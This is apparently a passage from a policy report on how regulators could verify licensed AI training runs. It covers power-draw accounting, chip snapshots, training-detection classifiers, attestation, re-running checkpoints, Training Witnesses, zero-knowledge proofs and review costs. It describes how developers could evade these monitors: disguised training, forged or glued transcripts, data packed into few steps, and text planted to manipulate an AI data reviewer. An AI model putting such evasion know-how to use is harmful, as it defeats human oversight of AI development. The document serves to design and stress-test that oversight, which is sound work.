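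Another method is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how well this could work on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. The number format that used the most energy needed about 13.5 times as much per operation as the one that used the least, and changing the numbers being multiplied altered energy use by a further factor of almost two. Chips that used the same amount of electricity could therefore have performed very different numbers of operations.

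In one analysis, a power reading could fail to rule out hidden work equal to as much as 1.16 times what the machine could do at peak speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. A schedule constructed for the analysis hid work equal to at least 0.41 of the same peak. With the strictest additional checks, which included re-running the declared work under observed conditions, the upper bound fell to 0.059.

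At peak speed, the 20,000 chips in the example could do 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 78 days. If the best bound of 0.059 applied to them, up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be hidden, which is 15 per cent of the pretraining budget. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, so the true limit may be lower. But Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter and read the chips' own energy counters. An inspector metering a whole building would face further errors.

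The remaining method is to check whether the chips' power use or network traffic matches the pattern expected from the declared work. Researchers tested this several times in 2026, with more encouraging results.

### Shavit's design

These experiments all cite Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposed a complete system for checking large training runs. It would work as follows:

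1. Low-level software on each chip interrupts it at random moments and saves the part of the model's weights in its memory. It also records a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if the weights did.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, consisting of the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
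4. The developer produces the transcript that explains each fingerprint. Inspectors test whether it is genuine, partly by re-running sections of the training on computers that both sides trust.
5. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know which chips each developer owns.

The system works because it is almost impossible to produce a given set of weights without doing the training that led to it. A snapshot of the weights on a single chip can therefore reveal a training run that used thousands of chips.

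Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips does 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared training over 30 days, the same amount that could go unseen in the accounting example. The training would need about 2,080 chips even if they ran at full speed. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of those chips would hold at least one after a month. A randomly chosen chip from the developer's full stock would then have a 2 per cent chance of holding a snapshot from the undeclared training, and an inspector who checked 116 chips would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sampling can therefore detect training that is too small to show up in the accounts.

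Covering the whole world would take more people. Shavit estimates that finding a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The design assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need many specialised chips, that inspectors can spot physical tampering, and that a developer can't forge a convincing transcript. Shavit presents preventing such forgery as an open research problem, because other researchers had found ways to fool earlier methods of checking transcripts.

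Shavit's system has considerable gaps. Developers had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Shavit also had no straightforward way to distinguish training from other data-centre work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The system does not cover small training runs either. Tülu 405B's preference tuning would take less than 15 chip-days on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, producing one or two snapshots across an entire cluster, which a random inspection would almost certainly miss.

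### Telling training from other work

Training a model includes steps that adjust its weights, which aren't needed for inference (running the model to answer questions). These extra steps leave a pattern in the chip's electricity use, which researchers have tried to recognise without seeing the model or the data.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine measurements Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. The classifier usually worked on a type of data-centre chip it had not been trained on, but transferred poorly between consumer and data-centre chips. The results also depend on the developer being unable to falsify the readings.

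An inspector can clamp a current probe around a chip's power cables instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, using five-second recordings. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learned the patterns of the declared work, rather than those of forbidden training, and raised an alarm at anything that didn't match. An inspector using this method doesn't have to anticipate every way forbidden training might be disguised.

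Monitoring individual chips in a large data centre would require a lot of probes, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers using a single power meter for the whole facility. When thousands of chips train together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power demand rises and falls with them. To detect this, the meter would have to take at least two readings a second. All the paper's data came from a simulation.

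| Experiment | Equipment and scale | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, nine types of chip, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy at identifying training | Detected 43–87% of the time in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200, models of 4 to 21 billion parameters | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and other work | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
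| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200, a model of 168 million parameters | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Caught all 188 episodes hidden within inference |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole facility | At least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate | At least 87% of the best-disguised runs over a day |

These are good results, but the largest physical test used eight chips, and the illustrative plan needs thousands. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but if 20,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, the inspector would receive about 2,300 an hour. The inspector would have to combine evidence from many chips before investigating, and the single-chip experiments don't show how well that would work.

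Kimpson's method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When he added a small amount of training to that recording, the monitor stopped detecting some hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work, so an inspector would have had no sign that it was failing. Testing the monitor on known training exposed some faults of this kind but not all.

However, the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In the simulated facility, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the detector. In small-scale tests, a model trained that way needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. A developer that wanted an extra 10 per cent of training might decide that hiding it wasn't worth it.

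Most of this research is designed for agreements that forbid training and permit inference. Under a licence, the developer is allowed to train, so detecting training during the approved run gives the inspector no new information. The methods also can't distinguish training on virology from training on French. They would be more useful after the approved run ends, during a pause the regulator has ordered, or on chips the developer says are serving customers.

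Network traffic might reveal more about how chips are working together, but the evidence is thinner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives traffic within a server a medium rating for feasibility, but warns that this traffic may not distinguish training from inference because both spread work across the server's chips. It gives a low rating to identifying large training runs by the number of chips in use, because an operator could divide the work into smaller jobs.

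### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

While a model generates its attempts during RL, the chips run inference, just as they do when serving a customer. This inference uses 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in the illustrative plan, more than half of the RL budget. It probably takes an even larger share of the RL time, because chips tend to run further below their peak speed when they generate text one token at a time.

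If utilisation is 10 per cent during generation and 40 per cent during training, the 20,000 chips would spend about 52 days generating attempts and 10 days learning from them. For more than four-fifths of the RL stage, a detector designed to identify training might register only inference. The experiments described above used ordinary training and fine-tuning as their examples of training, so they provide little evidence about RL.

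Counting chip-hours can also miss an increase in compute. If better software raised utilisation during generation from 10 to 20 per cent, the developer could produce twice as many attempts in the same 52 days. That would add 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 56 per cent of the RL budget, with no extra chip-hours. The illustrative procedure allows RL compute to rise by only 25 per cent, and an inspector who counted only chips and hours could not enforce that limit.

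The problem may spread beyond RL. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for regulation as models gain more from extra compute during use and the two come to look more alike. RL also weakens one of Shavit's safeguards against forged transcripts, under which the developer would record a fingerprint of its data before training. The developer can't fingerprint attempts the model hasn't generated yet.

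An inspector would therefore need records from inside the RL system, including how many tokens the model generated and how many it then learned from. Outside records could help confirm these. For example, if a developer said half its chips were serving customers, the inspector could compare those chips' output with the customers' bills.

### Attestation by the chip

In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Baker and colleagues describe how a chip could certify that a model came from particular code and data, and note that a limited version already exists as open-source software. The chip would also need secure boot, which prevents it from running unapproved software, because otherwise a developer could run some work without producing a certificate.

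Attestation would give inspectors far more direct evidence than a power meter, and it could cover RL as well as pretraining. But the chips may not be secure enough. Their owner has unlimited physical access to them, and designers have usually put speed before security. Baker and colleagues cite a case in which a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after they have sold the chips, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

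A separate device could do the checking instead. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a processor that could read an AI chip's memory, instructions, network traffic and power use. Its measurements would be harder to bypass if data the chip needs in order to run had to pass through it. Designers could concentrate on making the device secure without slowing the chip's development, but someone would still have to build and install it, and convince developers that it couldn't leak their secrets.

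A national regulator may need less security than a treaty between rival governments would. Shavit thinks remote attestation might deter most developers, even though a well-resourced opponent could defeat it. A company's engineers would also risk prosecution if they tampered with a chip, whereas a government's engineers might be acting on orders.

### Work at undeclared sites

All these methods cover only the chips the inspector knows about. In the example, a second site with 2,000 similar chips could add 10 per cent to the pretraining compute in the same 78 days, and measurements at the main site would not reveal it.

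Tracking chips is the best safeguard against a large undeclared site. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so governments could start tracking chips at those factories and record each later sale. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors confirm the location and owner of a random sample of chips throughout the chips' working lives, perhaps with an exemption for small quantities. Satellite images and intelligence work could provide further evidence.

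People who work on an AI project are another source of information. A large project usually involves hundreds of employees, as well as staff at its suppliers and data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend private channels for staff to report violations, with legal protection and financial rewards. These measures would need much less new technology than secure chips, but nobody knows how often employees would report violations they knew about.

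A licence could also require the developer to list every site where it trains or runs the model, including sites where it rents computers. Using an unlisted site would then breach the licence, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove what the chips there had been doing. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing they had sold to the developer.

Chip tracking is less useful for detecting a small amount of late training, which needs only a few machines. A regulator would be more likely to learn about it from an employee, or from tests showing that the finished model could do something the recorded training didn't explain.

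## Checking the data, architecture and methods that were used

Counting chips and hours can show roughly how much training a developer did, but not whether the model was learning French or virology. For that, an inspector needs the training record, meaning the stored data, code, settings and intermediate weights. The inspector then has to establish that the record is true and that it matches the approved plan. Re-running parts of the training is a good way to check whether the record is true. To decide whether it matches the plan, somebody often has to read the data and understand what a model would learn from it.

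### Committing to a record and re-running it

A hash is the short fingerprint that Shavit's chips would record. A developer can send a regulator the hash of a dataset without revealing the dataset itself. This commits the developer to that dataset. There is no practical way to find two files with the same hash, so if the developer later hands over different data, the hashes won't match.

The basic procedure for checking a run has five steps:

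1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the settings, the starting weights and the data it has ready.
2. During training, it saves regular checkpoints. It sends the regulator a hash of each one, along with hashes of the data and settings used since the last.
3. After receiving these commitments, the verifier picks some segments of the run at random.
4. The developer hands over the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, with the data and code. The verifier confirms that they match the hashes.
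5. The verifier re-runs the segment and compares the resulting weights with those the developer committed to.

If the developer logged ordinary web pages but trained on genetic sequences, the re-run will produce different weights. It will also reveal an unlogged change to the learning rate, architecture or reward.

The developer will not want its weights and data to leave its control. Baker and colleagues suggest running these checks on a small "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and secure the chips, and the developer would control what information leaves the site.

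The order of the steps matters, because a developer that knew which segments the verifier would choose could cheat in the others. In their paper on *SciCheck*, a system for checking scientists' training runs, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) also point out that if the verifier announces a fixed number of choices as training proceeds, the developer can fabricate the rest of the run after seeing the last choice. The verifier could avoid this by deciding separately whether to check each segment, with the same small probability for each.

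### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share f of the training steps differs from the record, and the verifier re-runs k steps chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one false step is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of steps that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

The number of checks needed rises about tenfold each time the share of false steps falls tenfold, so small additions of hazardous material are hard to detect.

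The chance of detecting hidden data depends on the share of training steps that contain it, not on its share of the data. The biological-data change discussed earlier would add 120 billion tokens of sequences to the illustrative plan, or 0.4 per cent of its pretraining data. If the developer spread them evenly throughout the run, almost every step would be misreported and a single check should reveal it. If the developer packed them into 0.4 per cent of the steps, 300 checks would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding one of those steps. Concentrated data has the most effect in late stages, where hiding it also takes the fewest steps.

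Re-running a few thousand steps is feasible. Suppose pretraining has a million steps of 30 million tokens each. Repeating 3,000 of them would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which 200 chips like those in the accounting example could do in 23 days. The verifier can only start from a saved checkpoint, so it might have to re-run many steps to reach the one it wants to check. Saving checkpoints more often reduces that work but takes more storage.

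The verifier also doesn't have to sample every stage at the same rate. Tülu 405B's preference tuning was too small for chip snapshots to catch reliably, but the same 200 chips could repeat all of it in under two hours. Re-running a small stage in full takes little compute, but the verifier can only do it if the developer has declared the stage. To catch an undeclared stage, the verifier should check that the model the developer uses or releases is the last one in the record.

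Nguyen and colleagues tested the sampling formula on three kinds of small neural network, with at most 500,000 parameters. They simulated cheating by training for part of the run and fabricating the rest, and the verifier re-ran ten segments of 50 steps each.

| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted chance of passing | Measured chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | At most 3% | 2–4% |
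| 50% | At most 0.1% | None passed |

The formula was roughly right, but Nguyen and colleagues tried only one way of fabricating a run and did not test cheats who adapt to the check. The researchers also calculate that a cheat who altered only one segment, for example to plant a hidden behaviour, would have been caught 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time.

Researchers tried to save work by looking for suspicious patterns in the statistics that the scientist training the model reported for each step. The best detector was barely better than chance at telling fabricated runs from honest ones, because the cheat had copied genuine statistics and added a little noise. A regulator that receives only loss curves and summary statistics should expect the same problem.

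### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced the re-running procedure in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. A match shows only that the logged data and code can produce the logged weights. Nguyen and colleagues recount that later researchers made false logs that passed the check and took less computation than honest training.

In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which adds tests intended to rule out forgeries. Baker and colleagues generalise their approach. They say a record must be faithful, meaning that the declared training really produces the declared results, and unique, meaning that nobody could feasibly have made the record without doing that training. Re-running tests whether it is faithful. To test whether it is unique, they propose a set of constraints, including these:

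- The starting weights and the order of the data come from random numbers that the developer didn't choose.
- Each checkpoint does unusually well on the data the model has just seen, because models briefly memorise recent examples.
- The weights never jump abruptly from one checkpoint to the next.
- The model improves roughly as scaling laws predict.
- Compute accounting shows that the developer had little spare compute for making a forgery.

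The test for jumps guards against gluing, in which a developer joins segments of two genuine runs and presents them as one. Only the join is false, so random checks would probably miss it, but the test takes little compute and the verifier can run it on every segment. Putting the data in random order stops a developer from arranging it to steer the weights towards a result chosen in advance. A developer that saves its best data for a final cooldown can't shuffle the whole run, but it could shuffle the data within each stage.

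The verifier also needs to check the code, because a developer could submit a "training" program that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. An exact re-run would produce the same weights, so it would not expose the fraud. Baker and colleagues would require the code to have the recognisable parts of ordinary training: one that makes predictions and measures the error, one that works out how each weight affected the error, and a short rule for updating the weights. The verifier could run each part separately and replace the second with its own version. The same inspection would show whether the architecture matches the plan, which makes architecture the easiest declared item to verify.

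Baker and colleagues admit that researchers have done only limited experiments on these constraints, and that nobody knows which combination would be sufficient. A clever developer might find a forgery that satisfies them all, but it would have to do so using only its spare compute and without knowing which segments the verifier would choose.

### Training Witnesses

Saving and moving complete checkpoints is the main expense of these methods. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a way to avoid most of it. Liu and Sharma wanted to make scientific claims about models easier to trust, for example by proving that a developer hadn't trained on the test questions, but a regulator would want much the same evidence.

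Software on the developer's machine writes a certificate as training proceeds. For every step, it records fingerprints of the data used, and of the weights and the optimiser's state before and after the update. It signs each record and links it to the one before, so that nobody can later remove or alter a step without breaking the chain. It then computes a random number from the record, so the developer has committed to the step before finding out whether the software will check it. In 1 per cent of cases, the software immediately repeats the step and compares the results.

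The main innovation is the fingerprint of the weights. At every step, the software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result, which is much smaller than the billions of numbers it would otherwise have to hash. An ordinary change to the model alters this result, and a change designed to preserve it has to modify many weights at once, which makes it harder to hide from other checks.

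If the software checks 1 per cent of steps, or about 10,000 in the million-step example, a run with 300 false steps has a 95 per cent chance of failing and a run with ten has a 10 per cent chance. The verifier doesn't have to repeat any training. It reads the certificate, which it can do on a single processor core, and confirms that the finished model matches the final record.

The certificate also includes fingerprints of short passages of the training text. A regulator with a list of forbidden papers could use these to search for the papers without seeing the rest of the data. But the search relies on exact matches, so it would miss paraphrases and translations.

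Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. It almost always detected replaced, added or removed training data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. A purely statistical method based on what models memorise did not reliably detect added data. The researchers also tried to train a 100-million-parameter model to change its behaviour without altering the fingerprint, and the system detected every attempt they reported. This test matters because the mathematical proof offers little protection against a change that doesn't alter the fingerprint. The software may then have to rely on comparing one weight, chosen at random from the whole model.

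The overhead was modest. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, split across two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same overhead applied to the illustrative plan, pretraining would take 93 days instead of 78. The system performed best when the model was split across several chips, because the software could copy data while the chips were communicating. This is encouraging for frontier training, which also involves a lot of communication between chips.

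Liu and Sharma's tests were still far below frontier scale. The illustrative model has about 150 times as many active parameters as theirs and needs thousands of chips instead of two. They measured the overhead over 100 million tokens, while the plan specifies 30 trillion. They describe the system as ready for academic and open-weight projects and do not claim to have tested it on anything larger.

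Trust in the software is a more basic problem. The repeated steps run on the developer's machine, under a deliberately scrambled program that signs the results. The authors assume that the developer can't forge that program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. For convenience, the program shares parts of its working environment with the developer's code, and the authors describe the protection against tampering there as "best-effort". This may be enough to deter a student from exaggerating a result, but a company with billions of dollars at stake and unlimited access to the machine is a much stronger opponent. A regulator would therefore want to run the signing program on hardware it controls, or to re-run some steps elsewhere as well.

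The rules would also need adapting for restarts. The verifier registers one attempt at a time and rejects any run the developer abandons, because a developer could otherwise keep restarting until a run happened to escape the checks. But developers can have honest reasons to restart, as Hugging Face did when it discarded a trillion tokens of training. A licence could allow restarts if the developer reported each one immediately and kept the abandoned run's certificate for inspection.

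### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust either the developer's software or its chips. It is a mathematical proof that somebody carried out a stated computation correctly, and it reveals nothing about the private data involved. For training, the developer would commit to its data and weights and then prove that the declared procedure turned one set of weights into the next. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version for fine-tuning in which the proof fails if the developer uses data the policy doesn't allow, exceeds a quota, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings.

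That would be close to an ideal check on a training plan, and a regulator could verify the proof in seconds. But the proof is hard to produce, because the software has to turn every multiplication in the model into exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are not built for, and keep track of every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. This kind of fine-tuning leaves nearly all the weights fixed and uses relatively little computation, so the slowdown would presumably be greater for full pretraining. Even if proving took only 1,000 times as long as training, proving all 78 days of pretraining in the illustrative plan would occupy the same chips for more than 200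 years.

Proofs of training have become faster to produce since *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. According to figures collected by Xia and colleagues, the fine-tuning scheme above takes 17 to 31 seconds per step. They see room for faster hardware and for number formats that suit both AI and proofs. Liu and Sharma also cite *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Pierre Peigné and colleagues, 2026), which they describe as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

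A developer could reduce the computing needed by proving only a random sample of steps, but at present, proofs for 300 steps out of a million would still take about as much computing as 300,000 ordinary steps, or 30 per cent of the whole run. The developer would also lose some secrecy. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

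| Method | Largest model tested | Extra work | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments, as in SciCheck | 500,000 parameters | Under 1.5 seconds to re-run ten segments | Its own computers and the secrecy of its choices |
| Training Witnesses | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time | Signing software on the developer's machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the step itself | The mathematics and its implementation |

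The SciCheck figure excludes the verifier's preparation. To set its tolerance for error and train its statistical detector, the verifier first completed its own reference run, which brought the total to between 1.5 and 2.3 times what retraining the model would take. A regulator could not complete a reference run for a frontier model, so it would have to set the tolerance by repeating short segments. For the next few years, re-running samples on trusted computers looks like the most realistic way to check a large run.

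### Keeping a record of a plan that changes

All these methods compare a run with a declared procedure, so they seem to need that procedure to stay the same. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues argued that a provenance system, which records where a result came from, can't require a fixed procedure in machine learning. Researchers seldom know the final architecture, settings or procedure until they have tried to train the model. If they have to commit too early, they must guess or write a plan too vague to check.

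Their solution fixes some things for the whole project, such as the dataset and what the finished model must achieve, and the rest separately for each attempt. Before each attempt they want verified, the scientists post a complete "blueprint" to a permanent ledger. If the attempt fails, they post a new blueprint, and the ledger keeps the old one with the verdict.

A licence could treat approved changes in the same way, as a series of numbered versions of the plan. Each entry in the log would contain the hash of the new version, the hash of the one it replaces, the training step at which it takes effect, and either the regulator's approval or the developer's reasons why approval wasn't needed. The developer would commit to the entry before training under the new version. An inspector who drew a segment from the middle of the run would check it against the version in force at that step. Marin,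 for example, added QK-norm partway through its 32-billion-parameter run, so segments from before the change should match the old architecture and later segments the new one.

A verifier should check every point where one version replaces another, because a developer could substitute different weights while making the approved change. There are few enough of these points to check them all. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their design, which doesn't require the committed segments to form one continuous run ending in the submitted model. A verifier could close this gap by checking that each segment begins with the weights the previous one ended with.

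Under SciCheck, scientists can experiment as much as they like without recording it, because the only danger is a misleading paper. This would be too permissive for a licence. An experiment with a frontier model may itself be hazardous, so the log would have to include abandoned branches and failed attempts.

### What re-running cannot settle

#### Whether the data is what its label says

If a developer commits to a dataset called "web pages" and trains on it, a re-run will match even if the pages are full of genetic sequences, so somebody has to examine the contents. Estimating a share takes much less work than finding a rare item. If the inspector draws 10,000 equal-length passages at random from the illustrative plan's data, about 10 should be biological sequences. Around 50 would suggest that the developer had used five times its allowance.

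This works only if the inspector can recognise a sequence. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could disguise biological data, for example by writing it in a code that looks like something else. They suggest several tests:

- compare the frequency of words and symbols with what is normal for that kind of data
- trace a sample of the data back to a public source or an outside supplier
- measure how well an existing model predicts the data, since ordinary text should be familiar to it
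- have a capable AI model read the data and look for anything suspicious.

A frequency test could wrongly flag unusual but innocent data, such as text in a rare language, and a check against a public source could miss a hidden message that somebody had planted in that source. An AI reader could cover far more text than a human and keep the data confidential by reporting only its conclusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of AI systems that do this kind of confidential work as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years to develop. It warns that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy, and that the data could contain text designed to manipulate the model.

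Cryptography could let an outsider ask about data without seeing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and model and later proves that its answers to an auditor's queries about them are correct. The usefulness of an answer would still depend on the query. For example, a proof that a classifier flagged 0.1 per cent of sequences would not show how many the classifier missed.

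#### Whether RL tasks match their description

A developer cannot fix the order of RL attempts before the model generates them. Baker and colleagues note that this removes one of the best defences against forgery. The developer can still commit to each batch after the model generates it and before training on it. An inspector could then repeat the training step exactly and regenerate a sample of the attempts from the saved weights, using the same random numbers.

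Training Witnesses covers any self-contained update to the weights, which would include the learning step. But much of what matters in RL happens outside that step, because a task may depend on a website, a human grader or a program that gives a different answer the next day. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that, in a standard theoretical model, zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every computation that consults such a source. They also show that this limit disappears if the source signs each answer. A developer could do the same with an ordinary log by having graders and approved websites sign their responses, so that an inspector could replay them later. The signatures would prove who gave each response, but not that it was correct.

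An inspector can't establish what an RL task teaches just by replaying it, even perfectly. A task labelled "software repair" might involve attacking a program, and the replay would reproduce the attack. The inspector would have to read a random sample of tasks and compare them with the definitions in the licence. The same sample could show exactly what text each grader received, which is the most direct way to check that no grader was given the model's reasoning.

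#### Whether a small difference is innocent

Computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips often vary the order for speed, and the differences can grow over many steps. Even an honest re-run may therefore not match the original results, so the verifier has to allow some error.

In the SciCheck experiments, the tolerance for an image-recognition network was sometimes as high as 0.84, so a segment could pass even if its final weights were wrong by 84 per cent of the distance they should have moved. One partly fabricated run passed this way, although the scientist had computed only 35 of the 50 steps in the segment that the verifier selected. Despite the wide tolerance, the verifier wrongly rejected about 3 per cent of honest runs of that network.

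Developers can force their chips to add numbers in a fixed order, though this usually slows the computation. Baker and colleagues think the slowdown is small for generating text, and report that in some experiments random variation in training was small compared with the signs of cheating. Re-running on the same type of chip, with the same compiled program, also helps the results match. A regulator should test all this before the licensed run begins, by having the developer repeat some short segments and measuring how far the results differ, so that it can later tell a breach from a rounding error.

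### People, and tests of the finished model

People inside the company commonly know much of what re-running can't settle. The engineers who built a dataset know what is in it, and those who wrote an RL task know what it is for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work as ways of learning from them. Whistleblowing and interviews are the most useful for a national regulator.

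For whistleblowing to work, employees have to know what their employer told the regulator. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of those claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that the company can't easily stop them from reporting a false one. A member of the data team who read "biological sequences: 0.1 per cent" would know at once if it was wrong. In interviews, employees might also reveal a violation without meaning to, because it is hard to keep a false story consistent across many people. Inspectors could protect trade secrets by agreeing on a narrow set of questions beforehand.

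Regulators and arms inspectors have long used both methods. Baker and colleagues counted the named contributors to three AI models as potential witnesses: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But most of those people would not know about a single late change to the data. If each person who knew had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it (an invented figure), the regulator would have a 64 per cent chance of hearing about it with 20 such people, and a 14 per cent chance with three. The number of witnesses may also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training those systems to report violations, though the company's staff could remove that training.

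Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside the company. They can ask about anything that looks odd and follow decisions as engineers make them. They might notice a dataset that nobody had logged, which a re-run of the logged data would not reveal. There is still little evidence that they work, because OpenAI's agreements with its assessors date only from November 2026.

Tests of the finished model provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's log. Undeclared training can change a model's abilities, as Marin's short side experiment with synthetic mathematics problems did. An inspector can also test whether the model has memorised a particular document. Memorisation is good evidence that the developer trained on the document, but its absence doesn't prove otherwise, because models don't retain most of their training data.

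If the developer won't let outsiders handle the weights, it could prove the test results instead. In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't tune the model to pass. The developer then produces a zero-knowledge proof of the score. Their prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations for a 13-billion-parameter model reading 512 tokens. This takes much less computation than proving the training, because the work doesn't grow with the length of the training run, but it doesn't show how the model acquired its abilities.

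An unexpected score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the model may have learned more from the approved data than anyone forecast. The regulator could respond by re-running every late stage in full, reading more of the data and interviewing the people who prepared it.

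## Changing a run under time pressure, and responding to breaches

A developer that requests a material change in the middle of a training run has to find work for thousands of expensive chips until the regulator answers. The longer the wait, the more tempting it is to make the change first and explain it later. The regulator therefore has to design the rules for waiting together with the penalties for breaking them.

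### What the chips do while the regulator decides

At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 idle chips cost $960,000 a day, or $28.8 million over a 30-day review. The 78 days of pretraining in the illustrative plan cost about $75 million at the same rate, so one such review would add 38 per cent to the cost of pretraining.

The $2 hourly rate covers more than the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. Spread over four years, that is about 89 cents an hour per chip, before electricity, buildings and staff. At that rate, the idle cluster costs about $430,000 a day. The largest clusters are much bigger. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. At $2 an hour each, leaving that many chips idle for a month would cost at least $144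 million.

These sums overstate the loss if the developer can use the chips for something else, such as serving customers, and understate it if a rival is close behind. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling that delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A 30-day review would use up a third of a three-month lead.

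The developer could pause until the regulator answers, continue on the old plan, or train a copy of the model with the proposed change. It would have to delete that copy if the regulator refuses.

| Choice during a 30-day review | Loss if the regulator approves | Loss if the regulator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | $28.8 million | $28.8 million |
| Continue on the old plan | Up to $28.8 million, if the developer repeats the month's work with the change | None |
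| Train a copy with the change | None | $28.8 million |

Pausing is never the cheapest choice unless the developer has other work for the chips. If approval is 90 per cent likely, training a copy has an expected loss of $2.9 million, compared with up to $25.9 million for continuing on the old plan. If refusal is more likely than approval, continuing on the old plan may be cheaper.

The cheapest option is sometimes unsafe or impossible. Marin could not usefully have continued its 32-billion-parameter run on the old plan, because the training had become unstable. Training a copy with the proposed change is reasonable when the main danger would come from using or releasing the finished model. For example, a developer that wanted to raise code from 20 to 30 per cent of its data could train a copy, provided that it gave the copy no tools, put it to no other use and trained no other model on its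 outputs. But if the change would give the model internet access during RL, the first hour of training could cause the harm that the regulator wants to assess, so the developer should wait or stay on the old plan.

Training a copy also puts pressure on the regulator, because a refusal after a month would destroy $28.8 million of work. A seven-day limit would reduce that to $6.7 million. Faster reviews would be better still, since cutting a review from 30 days to seven would save this developer $22 million in idle time, enough to pay for many reviewers.

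### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

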